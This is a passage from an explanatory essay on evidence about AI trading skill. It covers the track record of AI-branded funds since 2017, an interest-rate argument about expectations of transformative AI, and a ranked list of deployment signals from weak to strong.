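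A test before launch has a similar effect. Bridgewater would probably not have opened its AI fund if the $100 million trial had gone badly, and the average of 13.2% a year seems to include that trial. The effect looks small here, because the published figures imply a gain of only about 10% from the start until the end of 2024.

### AI-branded funds since 2017

The history of such funds should make anyone cautious about a new one. In October 2017, EquBot launched an exchange-traded fund that used IBM's Watson AI system to choose American shares. It got a lot of attention as the first fund of its kind, but by the end of 2022 it had fallen well behind the S&P 500. Sentient, a San Francisco company that used evolutionary algorithms to develop trading strategies, closed its hedge fund in 2018.

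High-Flyer, the Chinese quantitative firm that later created the AI company DeepSeek, did much better. It moved most of its trading to machine learning by about 2017 and managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. Late that year it apologised to investors for its losses and stopped taking new money. In July 2026 a quantitative fund in Hong Kong lost about 43% of its value as AI-related shares collapsed, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoälytyökalut ovat piensijoittajan ulottuvilla* (2026).

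There are too few cases to estimate a failure rate, and the early funds used far weaker technology than today's. But they show that firms will sell an AI-run fund to the public years before anyone knows whether the AI is any good. A launch is therefore weak evidence of capability, since firms are likely to launch such funds even when AI can't trade well.

### What interest rates reveal

A separate argument concerns investors' expectations about AI rather than their use of it. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish reason that people have less need to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon, and less reason to save if they expect it to kill them. Either belief should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In a standard model, if people's desire to save falls in proportion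 to expected growth, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the real rate by eight percentage points. Real rates were far below that level when the three first made the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. The main reply is that investors may be wrong, and those who know better can't easily correct the price, because a bet on higher rates pays off only once other investors change their minds. That may take years, or happen too late for the winner to enjoy the money. Interest rates could also stay low even if AI overtook every trader, because that alone might not transform the economy.

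### Signs of deployment, from weak to strong

The signs below are ordered by how often each would appear if AI could not trade as well as skilled people. A sign that would appear less often in that case is stronger evidence that AI can.

1. A firm says that it uses AI agents. Four in five firms in the British survey already do, mostly for work that leaves the decision to a person.
2. A firm launches a fund with AI in its name. Firms have done this since 2017 with systems that turned out to be poor, and the fees arrive whether or not the AI has skill.
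3. A trading firm signs a computing contract worth billions. It is risking its own money, but so far such contracts seem to be for specialised price models, and rivalry may explain part of the spending.
4. An AI-run fund has an excellent year. This is at least a result, though luck or factor exposure could produce it, and the public hears mainly about the winners.
5. A firm lets an LLM agent trade a large amount of the firm's own capital for a year or more, with nobody approving the trades. The owners would bear any losses, and they can see internal records that outsiders can't. They could still be mistaken.
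6. A firm removes most of the people who made a certain kind of decision, and its profits from those decisions hold up for several years. Rebuilding a trading team is slow and expensive, so few firms would take this step for publicity. Market making has largely passed this point with specialised models. Citadel, by Griffin's account, had not cut any jobs because of its research system.
7. An AI-run fund that someone outside the firm chose in advance earns alpha for five years, and an auditor confirms both the returns and the absence of human decisions. Choosing the fund beforehand removes survivorship, and the audit deals with hidden human help.
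8. Several competing firms hand the same discretionary decisions to AI, keep it in charge through a crisis, and earn more than rivals that still rely on people. One firm can be lucky or dishonest, but it is hard to think of a reason why several would make the same expensive change and all profit from it, unless the AI was at least as good as the people it replaced.
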